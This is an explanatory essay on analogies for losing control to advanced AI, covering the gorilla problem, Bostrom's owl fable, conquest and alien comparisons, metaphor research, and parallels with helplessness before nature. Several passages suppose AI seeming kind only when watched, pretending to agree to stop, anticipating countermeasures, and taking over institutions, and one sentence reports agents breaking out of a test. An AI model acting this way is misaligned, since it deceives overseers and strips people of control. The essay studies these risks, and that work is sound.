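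People often choose comparisons by surface resemblance rather than shared structure. Gentner describes an experiment in which participants had to argue for something using an analogy and could draw on films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When a film resembled the new situation on the surface, 70% of participants used it, compared with only 30% when the two shared a structure but looked different. This may help explain why talk of dangerous AI reminds people of *Terminator*, which has robots in it, more readily than of a company that its own shareholders can't restrain.

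### Gorillas and humans

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell points out that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas now have little control over whether their species survives. He calls the question of whether humans will end up in the same position with more intelligent machines the gorilla problem.

| Gorillas and humans | Humans and AI | Does it match? |
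|---|---|---|
| Humans are more intelligent than gorillas | AI is more intelligent than humans | Assumed, for some future AI |
| Their intelligence gives humans power over gorillas | Its intelligence gives AI power over humans | Plausible, but disputed |
| Humans want things, such as farmland, that conflict with what gorillas need | AI pursues things that conflict with what humans need | The main dispute |

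The first two relations are enough to conclude that gorillas depend on what humans decide, and therefore that humans would depend on what AI does. Only the third gives a reason to expect harm. Mountain gorillas, for example, are better off than they were in the 1980s, when there were only a few hundred. There are now more than 1,000, largely because people protect them, but they depend on human decisions as much as before.

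The obvious mismatch is that humans design AI, whereas gorillas did not design humans. Gentner's theory helps show why this difference matters more than, say, gorillas having fur. Design affects the third relation because developers can try to give an AI aims that don't conflict with human needs. If gorillas had bred early humans for kindness to gorillas over thousands of generations, gorillas might be much safer today.

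Those who take the gorilla problem seriously reply that developers don't write an AI's aims directly. They train it by rewarding some behaviour, then see what results. The gorillas in the example might have bred humans who were kind, or humans who were good at seeming kind when watched. So the mismatch makes harm less certain but doesn't rule it out, and it barely affects the conclusion about dependence.

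Another, more encouraging mismatch is that people can discuss superhuman AI before it exists and decide not to build it, whereas gorillas could not see humans coming. The gorilla problem is therefore a poor guide to what people can do beforehand.

### Owls, aliens and conquistadors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with an unfinished fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help build their nests and watch for the cat. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. Most of the others leave to look for an egg, and the few who stay behind find taming hard to study without an owl to practise on.

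The sparrows in Bostrom's fable bring the danger on themselves, so they are a better analogy for people building AI than the gorillas, who were just unlucky. But Bostrom also chose a bird that eats sparrows, so a reader who finds the fable alarming may be reacting to what she knows about owls. Nobody knows whether AI will have a comparable motive to harm people.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's "second species" argument is that advanced AI would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He doesn't name a particular animal, and he calls the argument very far from airtight. He also mentions a version in which aliens are on their way to Earth, and notes that with AI, humans get to build the aliens.

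Carlsmith regrets that such comparisons present a new kind of mind mainly as a threat. He contrasts two men who approached wild animals with affection. Craig Foster, a filmmaker, befriended an octopus off South Africa. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, until a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Both men were looking for a fellow creature, but the octopus posed little danger to Foster. Carlsmith adds that AI will be harder to read than a bear because developers train it to seem human, and it may have reasons to seem more human than it is.

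Stephen Hawking, Russell and two other scientists compared AI to aliens in a 2014 newspaper article. They asked whether people would simply wait if a superior civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades. Hawking had earlier compared an alien visit to Columbus's arrival in America, which turned out badly for the people already there. Someone who combines the two comparisons uses Columbus's arrival to draw conclusions about hypothetical aliens, then uses those aliens to draw conclusions about AI, and can make a mistake at each step.

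In a 2020 essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Hernán Cortés and other commanders took over large societies with small forces and without an overwhelming lead in technology, so an AI might not need one either. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. But tens of thousands of local allies fought on his side, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders.

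The Aztecs were as intelligent as the Spanish, so the conquest can't show what superior intelligence would do. It is better evidence of what can happen when defenders are divided. People might side with an AI to gain an advantage over their rivals, as some of Cortés's allies sided with him against the Aztecs. The Spanish also didn't succeed everywhere. The Mapuche, in what is now southern Chile, held them off for more than two centuries.

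| Comparison | What the stronger side intends | Speed | The weaker side's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | Usually no harm, which comes as a side effect | Thousands of years | Almost none without human restraint |
| Sparrows and owl | To hunt, unless somebody can tame it | The time an owl takes to grow up | Good before the egg arrives, poor afterwards |
| Second species | Left open | Left open | Poor if the two sides' goals conflict |
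| Alien arrival | Unknown | Sudden, but with decades of warning | Depend on preparation |
| Conquest | To seize land and wealth | Two years in Mexico, far longer elsewhere | Real, and better if the defenders are united |

These comparisons also suggest different policies, even to people who agree that AI is "like a more powerful species." Someone who thinks of owls will want to delay building advanced AI until researchers know how to control it, while someone who thinks of Cortés may worry more about rival governments making separate deals with an AI.

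### The case against AI analogies

Some critics want people to stop using analogies as arguments about AI risk. Their main complaint is that people pick whichever comparison produces the feeling they want. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, once repeated a comparison between training AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off its owner's face as an adult. The critics ask why she didn't choose a golden retriever, which people also raise and which seldom attacks anyone.

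The critics accept that an analogy can explain an idea or convey how somebody pictures the future, but they think it is usually weak evidence. To estimate how often raising an animal ends badly, a researcher would have to collect all the relevant cases, including the retrievers. The chimpanzee case shows only that a gentle upbringing can fail, not how often it does.

Critics make a similar complaint about the comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet modern humans use contraception. Nate Soares has argued that AI could likewise end up with aims its training was not meant to produce. The critics reply that each person learns from birth in their own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs of the same kind of system than one system that trained on the savannah and then moved to the city. On this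 view, learning within one lifetime is the better comparison for AI training.

The critics also expect AI, unlike an alien, to develop inside human society, learn from human writing and fill jobs that people designed, with buyers choosing the systems they trust.

Defenders of analogies reply that this picture is also a prediction about systems that don't exist. Even extending current trends involves guesswork, they say, because someone has to decide which trends will continue. With an analogy, others can at least see what the speaker is reasoning from and attack it. Defenders also say that most people need something concrete to think with, and they recommend giving a rival analogy next to one's own and explaining which fits better. In the interview where Cotra mentioned the chimpanzee, she and the host also discussed Google Maps as an alternative. The critics call that a weak rival because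 few informed optimists think advanced AI will be like Google Maps.

The defenders are right that some guesswork is unavoidable, but this doesn't justify choosing only frightening animals. People can draw wrong conclusions from a metaphor, even if LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, is right to suggest that the metaphor itself can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. It is better to check those conclusions against evidence from actual AI systems where there is any. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, and that is better evidence about AI than the behavior of apes, though only about the systems of that year.

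### Do stronger species usually destroy weaker ones?

Another objection accepts comparisons with animals but holds that people use too few of them. In nature, very unequal species often settle into one of three arrangements that are not disastrous for the weaker one:

- **Mutualism:** both sides benefit. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young. The wolves seem to find rodents more easily near the monkeys, and they leave the young alone. Humans could kill most of the world's bees but need them to pollinate crops.
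- **Avoidance:** fighting costs more than staying away. Swimmers who meet a jellyfish usually move, and nobody tries to rid the oceans of jellyfish.
- **Indifference:** the stronger side pays no attention. Most people never think about plankton.

According to this argument, an AI's greater intelligence wouldn't make disaster more likely, because it would make humans easier to avoid or work with as well as easier to kill. One reason people don't hire ants to inspect narrow pipes is that they can't explain the job to them, whereas an AI could explain a job to a human.

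The argument is a useful correction to the idea that the stronger side must want to destroy the weaker, but its conclusion depends on which species are counted. In an invented example, humans have no use for the habitat of 990 species out of 1,000, and all of these survive. Humans want the land of the other ten and wipe out eight of them. The extinction rate is 0.8% across all the species but 80% among those that were in the way. Whether humanity would be in the way depends on what an AI wanted and how much land, energy and material it needed, and we can't learn either by counting plankton.

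People can also kill out of indifference, as loggers kill rainforest insects they have nothing against. There is no reason to think that greater ability would make everything easier to the same degree. A farmer with a hand pump may share a river with the otters, then buy a machine that diverts the whole river.

The argument is a reason to think that losing control might not be terrible, but even if it is right, it doesn't show that people would keep control. Its proponents count domestication as a good outcome, noting that pet cats no longer have to hunt for food. But cats don't decide whether their owner moves house or has them neutered, and bees don't choose where a farmer puts the hive. If humans lived with AI on such terms and couldn't change them, that would be loss of control in the sense used by Bengio and colleagues.

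### Do comparisons change people's minds?

A comparison can affect a decision even when the resemblance is irrelevant. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked students what the United States should do about an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a smaller neighbour. Some read a version that recalled the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version that recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during that war. Students who read the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention.

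Later research tested metaphors as short as one word. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, but the crime figures were the same. Readers of the beast version were more likely than readers of the virus version to suggest catching and jailing criminals, and less likely to suggest dealing with causes such as poverty and poor education. When asked what had influenced them, participants cited the figures.

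In a second experiment, changing only the word "beast" to "virus" still made a difference. Asking participants for a synonym of one of these words before they read a report without the metaphor did not. In the last two experiments, the metaphor affected which issue participants chose to investigate further when it came at the start of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use an early metaphor to interpret what they read next. LawAI notes, however, that most people favoured law and order even after reading about a virus. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the metaphor's effect again when people chose from a list of policies.

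Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found no such effect in four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They pointed out that the original experiments had no neutral version, so the results could not show which metaphor had influenced people. They also thought that other phrases in the text, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", might have reinforced the metaphor. They therefore added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and a text without the supporting phrases. People became more supportive of enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they read.

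The first three of these experiments had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers made the fourth large enough to detect one. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) with two new experiments that found the effect again. They argued that public opinion on crime had changed in the meantime, and that researchers need current measures of it to detect a metaphor's effect. *Extended Metaphors are the Home Runs of Persuasion* (Thibodeau, 2016) found a stronger effect when the policy matched the metaphor, for example when social reforms would "treat" a crime virus, but not when more police would "treat" it.

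These experiments suggest that a single metaphor has a small effect, which appears or disappears depending on the wording and the state of opinion. A headline that calls AI a beast is therefore unlikely to change many minds, which fits Hou and colleagues' finding that human-like wording made little difference. The gorilla problem might have more effect because it links several relations and states a conclusion, but none of the crime experiments shows how much more.

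Comparisons may matter more when officials decide which laws apply. If lawmakers think of AI as a product, they will probably turn to product safety law, but LawAI points out that that law doesn't address risks during development. This would be a serious gap in a law meant to prevent loss of control, which could happen before a system is sold.

### What the public compares AI with

Ordinary people rarely mention conquerors or aliens when asked to describe AI. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They collected twelve months of answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted nearly 12,000 usable metaphors with software and by hand. Most fell into 20 groups, including these:

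| AI is like a... | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Less common |
| Assistant | 8% | More common |
| Robot | 8% | More common |
| Computer | 7% | Less common |
| Teacher | 3% | More common |
| Friend | 2% | More common |
| Animal | 2% | No clear change |
| God | 1% | More common |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

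Even when participants compared AI to animals, the animals were often tame. One compared AI to training a dog, although another chose a tame wolf that could be dangerous. People who think of AI as a calculator may find the gorilla problem baffling, because a calculator has no aims that could conflict with their own. Field found that experts were similarly split between seeing AI as a controllable tool and seeing it as an uncontrollable agent.

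The metaphors became more human over time. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether "he" or "she" would fit each answer better than "it", and the share of human-like answers rose by 34%. The score for warmth, or how friendly and caring the metaphors made AI sound, rose by 41%, while the score for competence fell by 8%. Americans were increasingly comparing AI to a friend or teacher while writers on AI risk were comparing it to an invading species.

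People's metaphors for AI were related to how much they trusted it. Their age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the month of the survey accounted for 12% of the differences in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors raised this to about 15%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised it to 21%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less. Those who compared it to a god trusted it more, even though a god is beyond human control, so people can evidently see AI as immensely powerful without being afraid of it.

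The survey can't show that metaphors cause trust. People may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it, and the survey couldn't track which came first because each month's participants were different people. Participants also gave their metaphor just before answering the questions about trust, which may have made the two answers more alike. And Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works, which encourages people to think about the chatbots they already use. Someone could answer "a calculator" and still think of gorillas when asked about living with a machine cleverer than any human.

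## Is being overpowered by AI like being helpless before nature?

For most of history, people could do little about disease, famine, storms or earthquakes. Humanity survived anyway and eventually gained some control over several of these dangers, which can make losing control of AI seem less frightening. This history is useful evidence of how people cope with powerlessness, but much weaker evidence that they could regain control from AI, because diseases and earthquakes don't make plans, and people had thousands of years to learn about them.

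### What helplessness was like

Historical records suggest that before the nineteenth century, about a quarter of babies died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before adulthood. Parents could keep a sick child warm and fed, but they had no antibiotics and did not know what caused infections.

The Black Death, an epidemic of plague, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352. Plague kept returning for centuries, and nobody identified the bacterium that causes it until 1894. Famines also killed many people, mostly through disease. According to *Classifications and Concepts*, a chapter on the history of disasters, typhus and dysentery spread in famines because people were malnourished, ate things unfit to eat, neglected hygiene and left their homes.

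In 1755 an earthquake struck Lisbon, followed by a tsunami and a fire. Together they killed an estimated 20,000 to 30,000 of its 160,000 to 200,000 people and made two-thirds of the city uninhabitable. Protestant and Catholic commentators both exaggerated the death toll to fit their accounts of God punishing a godless city. This dismayed the prime minister, the Marquis of Pombal, who ordered an official damage report, one of the first of its kind.

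People had some control even over earthquake damage. Filipinos traditionally lived in palm and bamboo huts, which the Spanish colonial authorities considered backward. When an earthquake ruined the Spaniards' stone buildings in 1645, the huts were easy to rebuild. Few scholars now think that nature alone causes a disaster, since the damage also depends on how people build and govern.

### How people coped

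In the 1910s, the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski lived among the Trobriand Islanders, off New Guinea. He reported that they used no magic when fishing in the calm inner lagoon, where poisoning the water was easy and reliable, but had extensive rituals for fishing on the open sea, which was dangerous and might bring in nothing. He argued that people turn to magic when their knowledge and skill are not enough.

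This explanation resembles compensatory control, the idea that people who feel little control look for order elsewhere. But the open sea was deadly as well as unpredictable, so the islanders may simply have been afraid. In 1971 the anthropologist George Gmelch, a former minor-league baseball player, described many rituals for batting and pitching, where luck matters a lot, and hardly any for fielding, where players nearly always succeed. Batting is rarely deadly, so uncertainty seems to encourage ritual by itself. But both men were describing groups they knew well, and neither tested this in an experiment.

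The rituals did not make the islanders passive. Malinowski stressed that they also relied on hard work and practical knowledge, and never expected magic to replace either. Likewise, people who pray about AI can still act, for example by writing to their political representatives.

People also cope by treating a natural force as if it were a person. *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster* reports on interviews with earthquake survivors, 60% of whom had felt helpless. Some had given up all hope during the earthquake. Many described it as a cruel or violent being, such as a monster or a giant, and some had begged it to stop. So being overpowered by an AI might feel more like being overpowered by nature than one would expect. But unlike an earthquake, an AI could understand the begging, and it might then agree to stop or pretend to agree.

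### How people ended smallpox

Smallpox killed up to three in ten people who caught it, and survivors rarely caught it again. Long before anyone knew about viruses, people in parts of Asia and Africa made use of this by infecting healthy people with material from a patient's sores, which usually caused a milder illness.

During an epidemic in Boston in 1721, the doctor Zabdiel Boylston tried this method, called inoculation, on about 240 people. Six of them (between 2% and 3%) died, compared with about 14% of people who caught smallpox in the usual way. The contingency of inoculation, compared with catching the disease naturally, was therefore about −0.12. Boylston did not choose his patients at random, so they may already have been healthier than the others. Still, anyone who doubted him could check the results within weeks by counting the deaths.

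In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox, a much milder disease, protected people against smallpox. Getting rid of smallpox took almost two centuries more. From 1967 the World Health Organization ran an intensified campaign in which teams looked for cases and vaccinated the people around each one. The last person to catch the disease outside a laboratory fell ill in Somalia in 1977.

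The campaign could succeed because of the virus's traits. It infected only humans, so it could not survive in animals and return later. Most patients had an obvious rash, so the teams could find them. The same kind of vaccine also kept working for as long as people needed it.

### Three hopeful conclusions

People who compare AI with nature may draw three conclusions from this history:

- Humanity recovers from disasters.
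- Repeated harm teaches people how to protect themselves.
- Helplessness can end, as it did with smallpox.

As with any analogy, these conclusions carry over only if AI resembles nature in the ways that made them true.

### Does humanity always recover?

Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record to work out how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be. They assumed that the risk is the same every year. If it were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving any one year would be 13,999 in 14,000. To get the chance of surviving 200,000 years, we multiply that number by itself 200,000 times, which comes very close to:

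e^(−200,000/14,000) = e^(−14.3) ≈ 0.0000006

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The result is about 1 in 1.6 million, so either humanity has been extremely lucky or the yearly risk is lower than 1 in 14,000. The same calculation works for other risks, and for the roughly two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Chance of surviving 2 million years |
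|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | Practically zero |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% | 10% |

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors conclude that the yearly risk from nature is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the record of the whole genus counts, it is probably below 1 in 870,000. The 10% in the table's second row is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is that high, which would also depend on how plausible such a risk was to begin with.

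An obvious objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a species needs a long time to develop science, any species that studies its past will find a long record of survival, even if its world was dangerous and its ancestors were just lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with several models. In the simplest, a species has the same chance each year of gaining the ability to study its past. Suppose this takes a million years on average, while extinction typically comes after 1,000 years. Nearly all such species die out first, and the rare ones that succeed do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years. They would look back on a short record, so our long one is evidence of low risk even in this model. Correcting for the bias raises the limit of 1 in 14,000 by a factor of only about 1.2.

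The objection succeeds if science always takes a fixed time to develop, such as 200,000 years. Every species that develops science would then have the same long record, so the record would be no evidence about the risk. The researchers find this implausible because chance affects almost all biological and cultural change. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but did not become widespread in Europe and western Asia until about 45,000 years ago. However, art is very different from science. Farming, which came before every known civilisation, began independently in several regions within a few thousand years, after the last ice age ended. That suggests the timing depended less on chance than the researchers think.

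Evidence from other species does not have this problem, because people could do the calculation whether or not those species survived. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has a yearly extinction risk of at most 1.8 in a million, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Both figures fit the calculated limits, which makes it less likely that our ancestors were just lucky.

But a species can survive a disaster without recovering from it. Europe's population took well over a century to return to its level before the Black Death, and the limits would be the same if plague had killed a third of humanity every hundred years. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) adds that civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so the survival of hunter-gatherers is weak evidence of whether a modern society would survive a huge volcanic eruption. A city of ten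 million people depends on food from elsewhere and can't move to another valley as a band of hunters could.

We can infer even less about AI from the record, because it covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If one in a thousand nuclear wars caused human extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest limit for all natural causes combined.

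Seth Baum uses a rough formula that illustrates the problem. If something has not happened in n years, the formula puts its yearly probability at about 1/(3n). For extinction from natural causes, n is 200,000, which gives about 1 in 600,000. For nuclear weapons, which had existed for 77 years when he wrote, it gives about 1 in 230. The nuclear figure is so much higher largely because the record is so short. Superhuman AI has existed for zero years, so the formula requires dividing by zero and gives no answer.

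### Does repeated harm teach people?

People learned a lot about smallpox, and more slowly about plague, from repeated outbreaks. In 1377, thirty years after the Black Death arrived, Ragusa (now Dubrovnik) began making travellers from infected places wait a month before entering. Its rulers did not know that a bacterium caused plague, but noticing that it arrived with travellers was enough for them to act. People may therefore not need to understand a danger fully to reduce it.

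People also learned things that were false. During the Black Death, crowds in many European towns falsely accused Jews of poisoning wells and massacred them. Other mistakes arise because only survivors can pass on what they think they have learned. Suppose 100 villages each hold a procession to keep plague away, and 40 escape it by chance. People in those 40 may credit the procession, while the people who could report that it failed in the other 60 have died or fled.

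With natural hazards, people could correct some of these errors because the same hazard kept coming back in much the same form. A doctor who learned how to inoculate people in one smallpox epidemic could use the method in the next. But AI developers replace their systems every few months, so a lesson from one system may not apply to its successor. And no one could learn from a loss of control that killed everyone.

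AI incidents can be easier to study than natural disasters, because investigators can often read records of what an AI agent did and then run the same system again under different conditions. Nobody could repeat the Lisbon earthquake with stronger buildings. A company that investigates its small failures this way might learn in weeks the kind of lessons that took generations to learn about plague. But this works only if the company still controls the system after the failure, and if the system behaves the same way when it is being studied.

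### Could people end their helplessness before AI?

Nature does not foresee what people will do. Suppose the sea rises above a town's four-metre sea wall about once in 50 years, and above five metres about once in 500 years. Adding a metre to the wall would cut the number of floods to a tenth, and the sea would not adapt to the higher wall. An attacking army would adapt by bringing longer ladders, digging a tunnel or bribing a guard.

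Diseases fall somewhere in between. Bacteria that happen to withstand an antibiotic survive and multiply, so the drug gradually stops working, even though bacteria don't make plans. Doctors have had to keep finding new treatments, with no end in sight. A capable AI might respond much faster than bacteria, and might even prepare for a countermeasure before anyone used it, since AI systems learn from human writing, including discussions of how to control them.

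The vaccinators also had working institutions. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign against smallpox during the Cold War, and smallpox could not take over the health ministries that organised the campaign. In a gradual loss of control, AI might be running the ministries, laboratories and communications that people would need to regain control, so they would have to rely on the same AI they were trying to control.

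The comparison with nature is too pessimistic in one respect, because people can still decide whether to build superhuman AI, whereas they never had a choice about whether earthquakes or smallpox would exist. People's history with nature therefore understates how much power they have before a loss of control to AI, and probably overstates how much they would have afterwards.

### Why harm by people feels worse

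People tend to react differently to natural and human-made disasters, and most would see a disaster caused by AI as human-made. In 1973, the sociologist Kai Erikson visited mining towns in West Virginia where a dam holding coal waste had burst the year before, killing more than 100 people and destroying about 550 homes. He later studied other accidents, including the one at Three Mile Island. According to The American Scholar's *A Newer Species of Trouble*, he concluded that people tend to accept natural disasters as bad luck, whereas technological disasters provoke "outrage rather than acceptance or resignation" because people feel that someone is at fault.

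The psychologist Andrew Baum, with Raymond Fleming and Laura Davidson, suggested in a 1983 review that technological disasters are more likely than natural ones to have long-term effects and to affect people beyond the place where they happen. Gibbs and Montagnino, in *Disasters, A Psychological Perspective*, credit the three with an explanation based on what people expect to control. People don't expect to control the wind, so a storm only makes them aware that they can't. But they do expect to control their drinking water, so when a chemical leak contaminates it, they lose control they had taken for granted.

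Baum, Cohen and Hall later studied people who lived near Three Mile Island and found that feelings of lost control, along with frequent unwanted memories of the accident, were related to stress that persisted several years later. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because constant stress may itself make people feel less in control. Technological disasters also differ from storms in other ways. After a leak of radiation or chemicals, people may not know for decades whether it has harmed them, and that could keep them worried even if they had never expected to be in control.

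Experiments can rule out some of these differences by describing the same harm with different causes. In four experiments, *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) found that people judged the same outcome, such as birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans caused it than when nature did. People also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. The researchers attribute this to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risks by a general feeling. But disliking an oil spill one reads about is much milder than years of distress, so the experiments can't show that losing control causes such distress.

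Blame also affects how people respond to a disaster. *Donate to Help?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in which people were less willing to give money to disaster victims when humans had caused the disaster. *Natech or Natural?* (2020) studied reactions to Hurricane Harvey, which hit Texas in 2017. People who saw the disaster as partly technological distrusted major institutions more, and worried more about future storms, than people who saw it as natural. The researchers accounted for differences between people before the hurricane, but some people may have blamed industry because they already distrusted it.

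Blame may also be a way of coping. Penn State's *Overcoming Disaster* reports that victims of technological accidents blame the companies and then themselves for not seeing the danger coming, and that this gives them a sense of control. If a disaster was somebody's fault, somebody could have prevented it. After a loss of control of AI, people might blame the right company, but punishing it would not bring its system back under control. Anger at AI companies could lead to stricter laws if it came before the loss.

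People also blame somebody when nature is partly responsible. In January 2025, fires in Los Angeles destroyed more than 16,000 buildings after a dry autumn and strong winds. The fires started in two places, and the authorities blame a person for at least one of them. The American Scholar reports that mayors and fire chiefs received the most blame, although they were not necessarily the most responsible. Some residents may have been less indignant because they knew wildfires have always been part of life in the region.

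### Would people come to see AI as a force of nature?

If expectations matter this much, people's reactions will depend on whether they ever expected to control AI. People who believe that AI can only do what humans tell it to might be the most shocked. About four in ten Americans believed this in the survey by Eom and colleagues. People who already think AI is beyond anyone's control would have less to lose, at least psychologically.

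After a gradual loss of control, expectations might also change from one generation to the next. A woman who once appealed to a human official about her mortgage might be outraged when an AI refuses her and no human can overrule it. Her grandson, who has never known anything else, might accept a refusal as he accepts rain. His calm would show only that he had never expected control, since he would have no more of it than she does.

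People might find the comparison with nature comforting because they assume nature is benevolent, which is a bad reason. *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* reports that many people think nature is inherently better than human activity, and that people who have lived through natural disasters believe this just as much as others do. Someone who pictures a forest will react to "AI will be like nature" very differently from someone who pictures plague.

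An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same description of an AI that nobody can overrule. One group would also read that living with it would be like living with the weather, another that it would be like living with plague before modern medicine, and a third would read no comparison. Researchers could then ask participants whether people would ever regain control and whether governments should act now. If the weather group felt calmer and wanted less done, the comparison would have changed their opinions without giving them new information about AI.

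### Living without control, or losing it

The view that AI would return people to a familiar condition has some merit. For most of history, people raised families, made music and told jokes under powers they could not resist. Many found meaning in religions that taught them to accept this. Even today nobody can control earthquakes or avoid death, and few people think this makes their lives worthless. Hardly anyone would ever have had a good life if it required control over the most powerful forces around.

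But we should not romanticise helplessness before nature. *The "most beautiful place" where "it's not possible to live"* reports on people in Bangladesh who live with floods and river erosion. One 26-year-old man, who had lost his house between five and seven times, had once hoped to educate his children. Now that his land was gone, he said he was just waiting for death.

People also made many decisions that nature did not determine. A drought could ruin a village's harvest, but landlords, kings and parents often still decided who owned the fields, who could marry and what the children learned. People sometimes resisted them or changed the rules. An AI that ran courts, schools and workplaces could intervene in all of these decisions, so its power would be more like a government's than a drought's, except that nobody could vote it out or overthrow it.

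The other view is that AI would end the control over nature that people have already won. About 4% of children worldwide now die before the age of five, and that improvement depends on people being able to run hospitals, test medicines and correct their mistakes. In a 2023 commentary for Project Syndicate, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek wrote that AI, unlike earlier inventions, is about "relinquishing control altogether" rather than mastering nature, and that it may make humanity irrelevant.

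Žižek's contrast is too sharp, because AI could help people control nature even as they lose control of AI. Suppose an AI eliminates malaria and nobody can overrule it. People would be safer from one of the oldest natural dangers, but they would depend on the AI to keep them safe. This could be better or worse than life in 1750, depending on what the AI did next. It might well be better for parents who would otherwise have lost a child, but they couldn't correct the AI if it later stopped protecting their children.

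Mistrust of nature can also go too far. In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith calls a fundamental mistrust of both nature and intelligence as such "deep atheism". His main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI risk. On this view, nature never cared about people, and a very intelligent machine won't either unless someone makes it care. The history of plague and infant deaths gives people good reason for this mistrust.

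Carlsmith shares some of this mistrust, as well as the worry about AI, but he warns that someone who trusts nothing outside human control may want to control everything. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that unrestrained competition will gradually destroy what people value unless they install "a Gardener over the entire universe" to protect it. Alexander acknowledges that central control on that scale risks producing another Stalin. Carlsmith points to the long record of harm by people who sought total power, and to the traditions that developed partly in response, such as individual rights and checks and balances.

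He also distinguishes trusting the world from loving it. A farmer can love a river without trusting it if it floods her land. She can build a wall against it without wanting to drain every river in the country. Applied to AI, this would mean keeping a dangerous system under control without giving any person or government unlimited power to do so. For most people, living under a dictator who controlled such a system could be much like living under an AI that nobody could stop.

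## How do people judge whether a loss of control could be undone?

Handing a decision to AI is much less risky if people can take it back later. They have to judge in advance whether they could, often from incidents that ended well. Research on other hazards suggests that people can be too relaxed about some losses and too pessimistic about others. Economists have worked out how much reversibility should matter to someone deciding whether to go ahead.

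### What is it worth to wait?

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that people could develop now or later. If people wait, they can still develop the land, but they can't restore the wilderness after building on it. Arrow and Fisher showed that waiting has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, when people may learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth.

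The same reasoning applies to AI. In an invented example, a company that deploys a powerful system now has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 600. It could instead wait a year and lose 10, but learn whether the system is dangerous and deploy it only if it is safe.

| Situation | Average result of deploying now | Average result of waiting first |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent and waiting reveals the danger | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30 | 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 |
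| The company can reverse the harm, for a total loss of 50 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 | 80 |
| The harm is permanent and waiting teaches nothing | 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |

In the first row, waiting is much better than deploying now, even though deploying now gains 30 on average, because waiting gives up only 10 and avoids any chance of losing 600. In the second row, the system is just as likely to go wrong, but the company should deploy it at once because repairing an occasional mistake costs less than delaying every time. In the third row, the delay has a cost and no benefit. A pause in AI development is therefore only as useful as what people learn during it. The OECD likewise says that the usual comparison of costs and benefits needs adjusting for the value of waiting only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

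Economists also measure the advantage of waiting in a second way, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two measures are related. Quasi-option value is what learning adds to the value of waiting, which in this example is 80 − 20 = 60. The other measure, from research on investment, is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 80 − 30 = 50. The 60 is also the most the company should be willing to pay for the delay.

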